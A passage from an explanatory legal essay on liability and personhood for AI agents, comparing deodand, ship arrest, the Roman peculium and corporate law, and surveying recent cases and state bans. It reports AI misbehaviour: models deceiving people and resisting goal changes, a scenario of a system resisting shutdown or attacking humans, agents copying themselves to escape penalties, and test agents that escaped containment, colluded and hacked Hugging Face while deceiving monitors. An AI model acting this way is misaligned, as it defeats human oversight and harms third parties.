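| Company owning only the van and the account | The company | The company, $200,000 | $200,000 (4%) |
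| Deity-style estate with a human manager | The estate | The estate, $200,000 | $200,000 (4%) |
| Ordinary liability | The operator | The operator, $5 million | $5 million (100%), if the operator is solvent or insured |

Under the English law of deodand, abolished in 1846, a jury could have forfeited the whole van because it was moving, or only a wheel to reduce the owner's loss. It could not have forfeited the bank account, which played no physical part in the cyclist's death. The Crown or a local lord would have received the proceeds, not the cyclist's family.

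The family does a little better if it can arrest the van as though it were a ship. It gets the $80,000, less the cost of guarding and selling the van, and does not need to identify the operator. As in the case of the *China*, the operator could not save the van by proving it had done nothing wrong.

If the grocery firm has set up a company that owns only the van and the account, the family can claim both, but may still get less than $200,000. Suppose the firm lent the company the $80,000 price of the van and took the van as security, much as Aron Salomon did with his boot business. The firm is then repaid first, and the family gets $120,000, or 2.4%.

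Under the Hindu arrangement, a donor might dedicate the van and the money to delivering meals to housebound people, and appoint a manager. The family would sue the estate and the manager would defend it. Indian judges developed these rules for land and offerings, not road deaths, so the 4% is an extrapolation from how managers pay a deity's taxes out of its funds. The arrangement's one advantage over the company is that if the manager sold the van to his brother for $1,000 the day after the accident, a person who relied on the meals could ask a court to undo the sale, as a worshipper did for the temple in Kanpur.

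Ordinary liability is the only rule under which the family could recover the whole $5 million, but it is also the hardest for them to use. An employer pays for an employee's careless driving, but an AI agent is not an employee. The family would have to prove that the firm was careless, persuade a court to treat the agent's driving as the firm's own, or show that the van or its software was defective. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, point out that an operator who has kept a system up to current safety standards may owe nothing. If so, the family would do better under a rule that gave them the van.

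### Fifty vans and one defect

Suppose the firm runs fifty such vans. If a single company owns them all, it has $10 million, so it can pay the family in full and keep $5 million. If each van has its own company, the family gets $200,000 again, and the other forty-nine companies keep $9.8 million. William Carlton's two-cab companies protected him in much the same way after one of their taxis hit John Walkovszky.

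Now suppose a software update makes every van misread one type of traffic light, and ten cyclists die in ten separate accidents before anyone notices. Their families' losses come to $50 million. The single company can pay $10 million, or 20%. If that $10 million is instead split evenly among fifty companies, the ten whose vans killed the cyclists lose everything and each family gets 4% of its loss. The families can't collect the remaining $8 million, which belongs to forty companies whose vans have the same defect.

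Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies both problems in a paper whose argument appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats legal personhood for an AI system as a grant of limited liability, and asks when its owners would still have enough reason to take care. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can weaken a per-entity capital requirement by splitting their business among many of them. He finds that even entities with a few units each keep most of the protection. Delaware's draft bill for companies run by AI agents also has capital rules, which raise the same question of whether owners could weaken them by splitting their business.

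Zucca's first remedy is to add up the liability of all entities under common control. In the example, the fifty companies would have to pay as if they were one. That would cover the damages for a single death, but the ten families would recover only 20% of theirs.

His second remedy targets the developer of the shared model, which is the business best placed to prevent a shared defect but currently bears only a small part of the harm. He compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make the bank keep at least 5% of the risk so it has some reason to lend carefully. With fifty separate companies, the ten families have $48 million of unpaid losses, and a developer covering 5% of them would pay $2.4 million. But Zucca thinks the developer should bear nearly all of the unpaid loss. If nobody can observe how much safety work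 it does, he thinks it should bear the full harm its defects cause.

Invented figures show why the share matters. Suppose a defect of this kind has a 0.2% chance of occurring in any year, and $60,000 a year of extra testing would prevent it. The expected harm is 0.2% of $50 million, or $100,000 a year, so the testing is worth doing, and a developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy it. The single company stands to lose only $10 million, an expected $20,000 a year, so its owners would not pay for the tests. The owners of the fifty companies stand to lose $2 million, an expected $4,000 a year.

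Capital rules borrowed from insurance would not fix this. Some insurance regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. A disaster that comes once in 500 years falls within that 0.5%, so the rule can leave owners with no financial reason to prevent it. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge a capital rule by how much care it encourages as well as by whether it keeps the company solvent.

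Developers could object that they do not choose the routes or maintain the vans, and that operators will be less careful if someone else pays. The objection has some force, but Zucca would make developers liable only for harm caused by defects in their models. The hard cases would be those where a model was reasonably safe on dry roads and the operator sent it out on ice.

### The slave's fund

Instead of setting up a company for the agent, some writers would give it a fund like the *peculium* that Roman slaves traded with. Nobody could sue a slave, so at first a merchant who sold him goods on credit had no claim against anybody with money. Roman magistrates gradually let such creditors sue the master. In one type of suit, they could recover only up to the value of the peculium.

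The fund, or peculium, still belonged to the master. The jurist Pomponius wrote that it was what the master had set aside, and that he could increase it, reduce it or take it back (*The Digest or Pandects*, translated by Scott, 1932). When a creditor sued, the master first deducted whatever the slave owed him. If the grocery firm's agent were a Roman slave who owed the firm $20,000, a tyre supplier with a $150,000 bill could collect $100,000 of the $120,000 account. In AD 222, according to Zwalve's *Callistus's Case*, a creditor called Callistus, who had done business with a slave, asked the emperor whether he could sue for the rest after the master insisted on this limit.

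Heine and Quintavalla describe six kinds of lawsuit against the master, three of which put no limit on what he could owe. If he had appointed the slave to run a shop or a ship, or had ordered the particular deal, he owed the whole debt. A master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund could also lose his right to be paid first and have to share the fund with the other creditors. A grocery firm that appoints an agent to run its deliveries looks more like the master who appoints a shop manager than like one who leaves a slave to trade on his own, so under Roman rules it would probably owe the tyre supplier the whole debt.

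The cyclist's family could not use the peculium, because the magistrate's edict covered "business transacted" with the slave, and killing someone is not business. A slave's wrongs fell under the older rule of noxal surrender. That rule makes no sense for an AI agent, because the firm would hand the family a copy of the software and keep using its own.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "digital peculium" that would work better, because agents would need registered capital or insurance for the damage they may cause. This is closer to compulsory car insurance than to the Roman fund, and if the policy covered $5 million, the family would get the full amount.

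Historians disagree about how far Romans used the peculium as a business tool. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, describe giving such a fund to a slave, sometimes one owned by several masters, as an indirect way to get limited liability. Andreas Fleckner replies that no surviving source shows anyone using it to organise a large venture, and that the rules suited such ventures badly (his summary is in Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on the Peculium*, 2013). Chesterman objects to the comparison because legislatures can already create limited funds, so an argument for one gains little from laws about slavery. Heine and Quintavalla do not treat Roman law as a blueprint either. They think its useful lesson is that magistrates added different remedies over time for different kinds of business instead of looking for a single rule.

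### An agent without a van

Suppose instead that the agent has no van and only manages a hospital's medicine orders, running on rented computers and paying its bills from the same $120,000 account. It cancels an order by mistake, a patient dies, and the damages are again $5 million.

A coroner's jury would have trouble finding anything to forfeit. The computers belong to a cloud company that rents them to thousands of customers, and another copy of the program costs almost nothing to make. In an action in rem, the court could freeze the account, which would cover 2.4% of the loss. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could also "arrest" the agent's core software.

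Arresting a ship works because there is only one of it. While the marshal holds the *Marta* at Norfolk, it cannot carry cargo to Rotterdam. But if a court orders a cloud company to stop running a program, the operator can start the same program on another company's computers within minutes. To have the same effect, the order would have to bar the operator from running any copy, and then the case is a lawsuit against the operator. The exception is an agent that depends on something its operator cannot duplicate, such as a licence, a customer list or the money in the account.

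It is also unclear which copy or copies of the agent the family should sue. Suppose forty copies were working for the hospital that day, and copy 17 cancelled the order, finished its other tasks and shut down. The family could sue copy 17, all forty copies, or every copy of the same model, including those working for other customers. Suing copy 17 makes sense if the aim is to blame whichever copy made the mistake, but it no longer exists and the family would get nothing. Suing all forty as one defendant makes more sense, because they share an account that could pay the family. Suing every copy of the model amounts to suing the developer.

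Shutting down copy 17, if it were still running, would not make the other thirty-nine safer if they share its flaw. A medieval jury did much the same when it forfeited one moving part of a mill and let the miller go on grinding. The shutdown could also erase the copy's working memory, which may be the best record of why it cancelled the order. Correcting the model or banning its use for medicines would protect the next patient, and a regulator can order either without treating any copy as a person.

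Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent may be able to escape a penalty by copying itself and getting new credentials, whereas people cannot easily change their bodies or relationships. They compare this to a phoenix company, which owners set up to carry on a failed business without its debts. They propose making an agent's identity harder to replace. An agent might have to register, or use a cryptographic address that others can recognise, and it could then lose its access to networks, its bank account or its computing power. Registration would then serve the same purpose as the ship's hull, but only if banks and cloud companies refused to deal with unregistered agents.

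Leibo and colleagues' best example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own computers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes a death, the family gets nothing under ordinary liability because there is no operator to sue, but a claim against the agent's account might get them $120,000. Leibo and colleagues expect such cases to become common, and they doubt that requiring a human sponsor for every agent would be enough, since sponsors can die or hide behind anonymous companies. A compulsory deposit, paid before the agent starts work, would deal with both problems. The family would claim on the deposit, much as a shipowner's creditor claims on an insurer's promise, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent was a person.

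### An agent that answers back

The comparison with ships and idols also fails because some AI agents change what they do when they expect a penalty, which ships and idols cannot do. Tests have found models that deceived people or resisted attempts to change their goals. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, take this as evidence that capable systems will act strategically.

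Salib and Goldstein consider a future in which AI systems do most work better than people and have goals that differ from ours. Under current law, such a system would belong to the company that made it. If its goals turned out to be wrong, the company would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening it with punishment would do little to deter it, because it would already expect to be switched off or retrained.

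They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain from cooperating but each does better by attacking. Suppose humans and the AI system each score 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Whatever the other does, each side scores one point more by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1.

Salib and Goldstein would give such systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs done to them. Nobody would be left to enforce a treaty between people and AI systems not to destroy each other, but courts could enforce small bargains between them, such as computing time in return for a new medicine. If peaceful trade adds 5 points for each side, mutual peace is worth 8 to each, more than the 4 a side would get by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking is still the better response to a partner who attacks,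 so each side needs some confidence that the other will keep the peace.

They reject a right not to be switched off as a substitute because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew more powerful. It would also only move a benefit from one side to the other, while trade creates new benefits.

Salib and Goldstein answer the objection that a system able to do everything better than people would have no reason to trade with them. They reply that it might still buy human work to free its own time for something more valuable, as a surgeon who types fast still hires a typist. That is a sound argument for some trade, but it does not guarantee that trade will be worth more to the system than taking what people own. Another worry is that property would give a hostile system the means to do more harm. Salib and Goldstein do not claim to have removed this danger, and call private-law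 rights "not a panacea". They argue that lawmakers can impose duties on a system that has something to lose.

To test that argument on the van, suppose the agent owns the van and the account, wants to keep them, and can save $500 a year by driving faster, which adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. The expected harm is $5,000 a year. But the agent can lose only its $200,000, so its expected loss is $200 a year and it will speed. A solvent operator that had to pay the full $5 million would make it slow down. Property gives an agent a reason to behave, but only up to the property's value, the same weakness Zucca finds in thinly funded companies.

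An AI agent can also give its own account of an accident. Nobody could ask the *China* why she hit the *Kentucky*, and the Mullick family's idol was represented only by relatives who were each arguing for themselves. The cyclist's family could ask the agent why the van ran the light, and it might answer that the firm had told it to cut ten minutes from the route. That answer would be very useful to the family, but it might be false. The agent may not be able to report accurately on its own workings, and the firm that trains it has a reason to teach it to take the blame. Courts would need the original logs. When the agent's account and its operator's disagree, it might also be worth copying Lord Shaw's solution for the idol, which was to appoint a representative with no stake in the quarrel.

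### Whether anyone stands behind it

The ability to answer questions bears on Solaiman's (2016) argument against robot personhood in *Legal personality of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees*. He argued that a legal person must be able to hold rights and perform duties, and that using a right takes awareness and choice. Companies and idols have neither, but he thought they qualified because people supply both. Directors decide for the company, and the manager expresses the idol's will. Nobody does this for a robot, so in his view it is more like a chimpanzee, whose claims New York courts had rejected.

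Solaiman was writing about industrial robots with little control over what they did. An agent that can read a contract, explain what it requires and carry it out comes closer to meeting his test than they do, although it may or may not be aware of anything. His test would also exclude babies, and so would the New York court's reasoning about chimpanzees.

His point about the people behind the person is stronger, because it explains who loses when a court fines a company. But it does not separate companies from AI agents as cleanly as he suggests. The grocery firm stands behind its agent just as shareholders stand behind a company. If the agent became a legal person, the firm would still be there, and the main change would be that the family could no longer hold it liable. His argument better supports the conclusion that an agent with an operator does not need personhood, and that the hard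 case is an agent whose owner has died.

Other opponents of AI personhood worry more about abuse than about awareness, and they can point to the International Tin Council. A group of governments set up the Council to manage the world tin price, and it borrowed heavily. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its creditors, and English courts refused to make the member states pay because the debts belonged to the Council. Victims of an AI person without money would be in the same position. Their position might be worse if the AI had no operator, because there would be no one behind it for a court to hold liable.

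Compulsory capital or insurance would answer this objection if lawmakers set the amounts high enough. It would also weaken the case for personhood, because if the law made the operator insure the van for $5 million, the insurer would pay the cyclist's family whether or not the agent was a legal person.

### A bundle or two boxes

Leibo and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask whether an AI system really is a person. Like Kurki, they treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties, but they put more emphasis on lawmakers' freedom to grant some of these without the others. An AI agent with no owner might get only the duties of a ship, so that a court could seize its money. A family that had spent decades with an AI trained on a dead grandmother's letters might want it to have a status more like the Whanganui River's, with people who owe it care. Neither status would require giving the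 AI a vote or finding that it was conscious.

Alexander and colleagues think an entity cannot be both a fictional person, like a company, and a person whom the law recognises, like a human being. The United Nations calls this recognition legal identity, and in most countries it brings rights such as due process and freedom from slavery. On this view, the legal person in the New Zealand river case is the organisation of people that looks after the river, rather than the river itself. Similarly, the company that owns the van is a legal person, and the agent driving it is part of the company's equipment.

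Leibo and colleagues regard this division as left over from a search for the essence of personhood. Some history supports them, since married women under coverture and enslaved people charged with crimes did not fit neatly into either group. Alexander and colleagues can reply that those people were human beings whom the law treated wrongly, so the cases show an injustice and not a third category. They also worry that if courts keep classing every AI system as an object while people try to marry their companion robots or leave them money, the rulings will contradict each other, so they think some future systems may need to count as persons. A freely divided bundle could also cause contradictions, if a system could sign a contract in one country but was only property in another.

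The two views would have very different consequences after an accident. If the agent is one more bundle of duties, a court can seize its account, sell its software and shut it down. If it has a legal identity, the grocery firm could not own it, and a judge could not sell it to pay the cyclist's family, any more than he could sell a human driver.

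## What courts and legislatures have decided about AI agents

Judges and legislators have mostly dealt with AI agents one problem at a time. They have decided who owes the money when a program makes a contract, whether a company can blame its software for a mistake, and whether a machine can be an inventor. They could answer most of these questions without deciding the legal status of AI systems, but several American states have passed laws on that too.

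### Who owes the money on an agent's contract

In 1999 American law reformers drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has since adopted. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or responds to a transaction without anyone reviewing it. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody at either firm knew about the deal. The firms that use the programs owe the money, and the programs get no rights or duties. Chesterman compares this to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer.

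Suppose a firm needs 200 tyres at $100 each, but its AI agent orders 400 from a dealer's sales program. The firm owes $40,000, just as a Roman master who appointed a slave to run a shop owed the shop's debts in full. The answer is less clear if the agent orders 20,000 tyres. The Act has a special rule for a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a program that gives them no chance to correct it, but it leaves most other mistakes to ordinary contract law.

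The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national laws. It covers mistakes made by the program itself. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a system's actions count as those of the person who uses it. But the other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this. If a firm's purchasing program ordered 20,000 tyres, a dealer who knew that the firm had fifty vans could not hold it to the order. He could probably hold it to an order for 400, since a careful buyer might want spares.

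In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the firm could not profit from an obvious mistake. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. They found that he had not expected anyone to trade at those prices by mistake, so the exchange had broken its contract by reversing the trades.

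Chesterman thinks contract law can handle such mistakes without creating new legal persons. The Singapore ruling supports this view for programs that follow fixed rules. The ruling is harder to apply to an agent that works out its own bids, because its programmer may never have thought about the price of tyres.

### Whether a company can blame its software

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after the flight, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online.

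In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

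The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline did little to develop its argument. But if the argument had succeeded, Moffatt would have had a claim against a chatbot with no money. Chesterman sees the same danger in making a self-driving car a legal person.

A California statute, AB 316, has ruled out a similar excuse since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault. If the grocery firm's van kills a cyclist, the firm cannot escape liability by proving that the agent ran the red light on its own, but it may still win by proving that it chose, tested and supervised the van carefully. A careful operator therefore has a good chance of paying nothing under AB 316, unlike the owners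 of the *China*, who lost money without being at fault.

Criminal law is harder to apply. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into how a man had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan a mass shooting. Uthmeier said his prosecutors would charge a person with murder for giving the same advice (Kaste, 2026, *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*). Prosecutors can charge an American company with its employees' crimes, but a chatbot is not an employee and cannot be guilty of a crime, so they have to find a person who committed one.

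Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Kaste that there is "a hole in the law". She thinks courts may need to separate an AI system's actions from its user's, as they do when employees break company rules to commit crimes. That comparison would give companies only limited help, since the court upheld Hilton's conviction even though its purchasing agent had disobeyed instructions. Solum, whose 1992 essay asked whether a program could be a trustee, told Kaste that lawmakers could let AI systems own shares and face lawsuits whenever they liked. But he would not hold today's systems criminally liable, because they lack the capacities that people associate with moral beings.

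### Stephen Thaler's inventor

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, built an AI system called DABUS and named it on patent applications around the world as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. He claimed the patents for himself, as the owner of DABUS.

Stephen Thaler applied for patents in several countries, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In 2022 a US appeals court held that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be a human being, because the Act uses the word "individual". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court also held that an inventor must be a natural person. It rejected Thaler's other argument, that he owned whatever DABUS invented, as a farmer owns his cow's calf. An Australian judge had accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022.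 South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not examine whether inventions meet the legal requirements for one.

Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture that another of his systems had made. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Judge Patricia Millett pointed out that the author owns the copyright from the start, and a machine cannot own property. She also noted that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and that the author's widow or children can inherit rights in it. The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026, ending the case.

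Companies cannot have widows either, but they can be authors. Under the Copyright Act, an employer is "considered the author" of what its employees write for it. Millett emphasized the word "considered" because Congress had treated companies as authors without pretending that they wrote anything. Kurki similarly thinks courts treated ships "as if" they were persons. Congress could use the same wording to give the user of an AI system the copyright in the system's output, without making the system a legal person.

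The Thaler cases do not prevent people from patenting inventions they make with the help of AI. Thaler lost partly because he insisted that he was not the inventor. A drug company can avoid his problem by naming a chemist who made a real contribution, so it has much less reason to fight for machine inventors than shareholders had to fight for corporate rights.

### Europe's electronic persons

In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot that Chesterman describes as essentially a chatbot with a face. The same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" as a long-term option. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

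Chesterman objects that owners would then have a reason to move their risks onto electronic persons. He accepts that company law creates the same temptation and has safeguards against it. A limited company has to put "Ltd" or something similar in its name, and judges can sometimes pierce the corporate veil. Legislators could copy these rules for AI systems. But he thinks a system that a human could manipulate to avoid liability probably did not deserve separate legal personhood.

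In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter urging the European Commission to reject legal personhood for robots. They argued that a robot could not have the legal status of a human being, because human rights would come with it, or that of a company or trust, because those have people behind them who direct them. Solaiman had made much the same argument in 2016, and both leave open the hard case of an agent that has outlived its owner.

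Parliament changed its mind in October 2020, resolving that AI systems should have no legal personhood. It asked instead for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for operators of high-risk systems. Operators would have to carry insurance and would owe at most €2 million for a death or injury. If a cyclist's family had lost €5 million and the van counted as high-risk, the family could recover at most 40% of its loss. American shipowners have had a similar cap since 1851, but the operator's cap would not fall if the van were wrecked.

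The Commission did not adopt that plan and instead proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have still required proof of fault but made fault easier to prove. The directive would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments and Parliament to agree on it.

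The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its developer liable for defects as a manufacturer. A victim must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a judge must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

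The directive sets no ceiling on damages, so the cyclist's family could claim the whole €5 million from the company that made the van's software. The company might avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of AI models are likely to use that defence often, since they cannot fully explain what their models do. National governments may restrict the defence. Only human beings can claim under the directive, so a company would need to sue under other rules if an AI agent damaged its servers.

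### Four states that exclude AI

Idaho was the first American state to legislate against AI personhood. Liebman (2026) recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that Tammy Nichols, who introduced the proposal in 2022, warned other legislators about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee later passed their own laws against AI personhood.

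| State | In force | Wording on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | July 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | April 2023 | "Person" does not include AI |
| Utah | May 2024 | Government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI |
| Tennessee | April 2026 | "Person" does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine |

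Only Idaho and Utah prohibit AI personhood outright. The other two states changed the general definition of "person" that judges use when they read statutes, so a legislature could still write a different definition into a particular law. Liebman explains that North Dakota's bill began as a prohibition that also covered corporations and government bodies. The final text, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, dropped the prohibition and counts organisations and governments as persons. The House passed it by 85 votes to 5, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1361* (2023).

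FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records that the companion to Tennessee's House bill became law in April, after the House had passed its version by 93 votes to 2. Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation, dates the law to 23 April. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the state's bill as pending in late June.

Idaho's ban on AI personhood, in the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), explicitly preserves the legal status of any corporation or other business entity that the state recognised before July 2022. The sponsor of Utah's bill, Walt Brooks, told a hearing that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", although Utah also treats companies as legal persons. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* attributes this inconsistency to a theory of personhood based on human genetics, which cannot account for corporations.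 Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, wants Idaho to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the status of companies run by AI systems. Delaware's draft bill would create such a company, called an AIC.

Utah's ban also affects other legal persons in this history. It covers eleven kinds of thing, including land, bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects, according to Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024). It also covers real property, which the Utah Code (2024) defines to include buildings. Courts count as government bodies under the law, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The English Court of Appeal let the Pathur temple sue over its stolen bronze in 1991, but a Utah state judge apparently could not do the same under the ban. The Whanganui River would have the same difficulty. The ban should not affect the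 arrest of ships, which federal courts handle.

Legislators who chose these examples were often thinking more about nature than about AI. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill with Utah's list of eleven categories, according to The Regulatory Review. Legislators in South Carolina and Missouri used the same list.

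Bills in several other states have stalled or are still pending. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a ban in March 2026. The bill's sponsor wanted to stop people from using AI to avoid accountability, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists the bill's last recorded action in April, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the sponsor might try again with new versions of his AI proposals.

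Missouri's Senate passed a bill on 6 May that would have declared AI systems non-sentient and set rules on who pays for the harm they cause. Bos (2026) opposed it on behalf of NetChoice, a technology trade group, citing its "untenable regulatory and liability regime" in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*. A House committee voted against it on 12 May, the day of the hearing, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1012* (2025). A related bill would have let judges pierce the corporate veil to make parent companies pay for AI harm, according to LegiPlex's *Missouri Senate Bill SB859* (2026). Owners who use separate companies to limit their liability, as William Carlton did with his taxis, would have had more to fear from that rule than from a declaration that AI is not sentient.

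Ohio's bill goes further than the four enacted laws. Under it, an AI system could not marry, own property, lead a business or bear liability, and its user would be liable instead (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told Kaste that "it is the human responsible before the court". In Kentucky, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative, proposed a law in September 2026 under which AI could not count as a person or shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The criminal liability provision may matter more to prosecutors. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, described it as stopping people from avoiding responsibility just because they used AI to carry out a crime.

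Supporters of the bans can point to the way companies won rights in court. Ehrett (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that lawyers could build a plausible case for AI personhood by analogy with corporate rights. Companies gained rights in a similar way after 1886, when judges came to treat Chief Justice Waite's remark about railways as settled law. A statute would stop a state judge from recognizing AI personhood by this analogy, but it could not bind a federal judge interpreting the US Constitution.

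The Regulatory Review objects that the bans never expire. No current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under the leading theories, but in a survey of 582 AI researchers the median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that some system will have inner experience within a decade. The Review proposes a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. An expiry date would force legislators to look at the question again, whereas repeal, though possible at any time, takes a majority willing to vote for it.

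Idaho's and Utah's bans on legal personhood for AI probably matter most to judges. The Bombay High Court recognised the god at Dakor as an owner without a statute, because it had to decide who owned the offerings. An Idaho or Utah judge with a similar problem about an ownerless AI agent's bank account would have to solve it without recognising the agent as the owner. The Nonhuman Rights Project has asked a Utah court to strike down that state's law as vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

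### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

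California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November, but named no agents as defendants. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety. He alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents, but publicly disclosed only 27. He also claims public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

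Both claims concern what OpenAI itself did, so Bonta does not need to prove that an agent intended anything or to treat the agents as employees. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes his description of models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Such deception by a human defendant would be evidence of a guilty mind, but Bonta uses it as evidence that the company was developing something dangerous without proper safeguards.

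He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Under AB 316, defendants cannot blame an autonomous AI system, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The earlier incidents would make that argument harder for OpenAI.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This has some force as a complaint about fairness but is weaker as a legal defence, because a whole industry can be careless. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reported that OpenAI said it was working on the problem.

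The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe up to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted every Californian the company had misled as a violation, the total could reach billions. Bonta has also asked for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders that would make OpenAI change how it works. The orders could matter more than the fines, since they would cover the company's future tests regardless of which copies of a model it used.

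California has chosen a different remedy for public nuisance than Michigan did when it confiscated Tina Bennis's Pontiac. Confiscating the 700 agents would achieve little, because OpenAI could run new copies the same day.

Florida has also sued OpenAI over an alleged public nuisance, and the state's attorney general wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". John Walkovszky also tried to hold William Carlton personally liable, but he had to challenge the legal separation between Carlton and the taxi companies. Florida can avoid having to do the same if it proves that Altman himself did wrong.

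### The older rules these choices resemble

Legislators have so far shown little interest in legal tools that act against a thing itself. None of these laws would let a victim arrest an AI agent like a ship or make the agent forfeit to the state as a deodand, and none of these legislatures has given an agent its own fund to pay victims. The contract rules most closely resemble the Roman law on shop managers, and the European Parliament's abandoned liability cap resembled the one for shipowners.

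The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would come closer to the rule in the *China*. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If that means liability without proof of carelessness, Hugging Face could recover from a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. The *Kentucky*'s owners recovered in much the same way for the fault of a pilot whom the *China*'s owners had not chosen. But their claim could not exceed the value of the *China*, whereas a developer's liability, without a cap, would extend to everything it owned.

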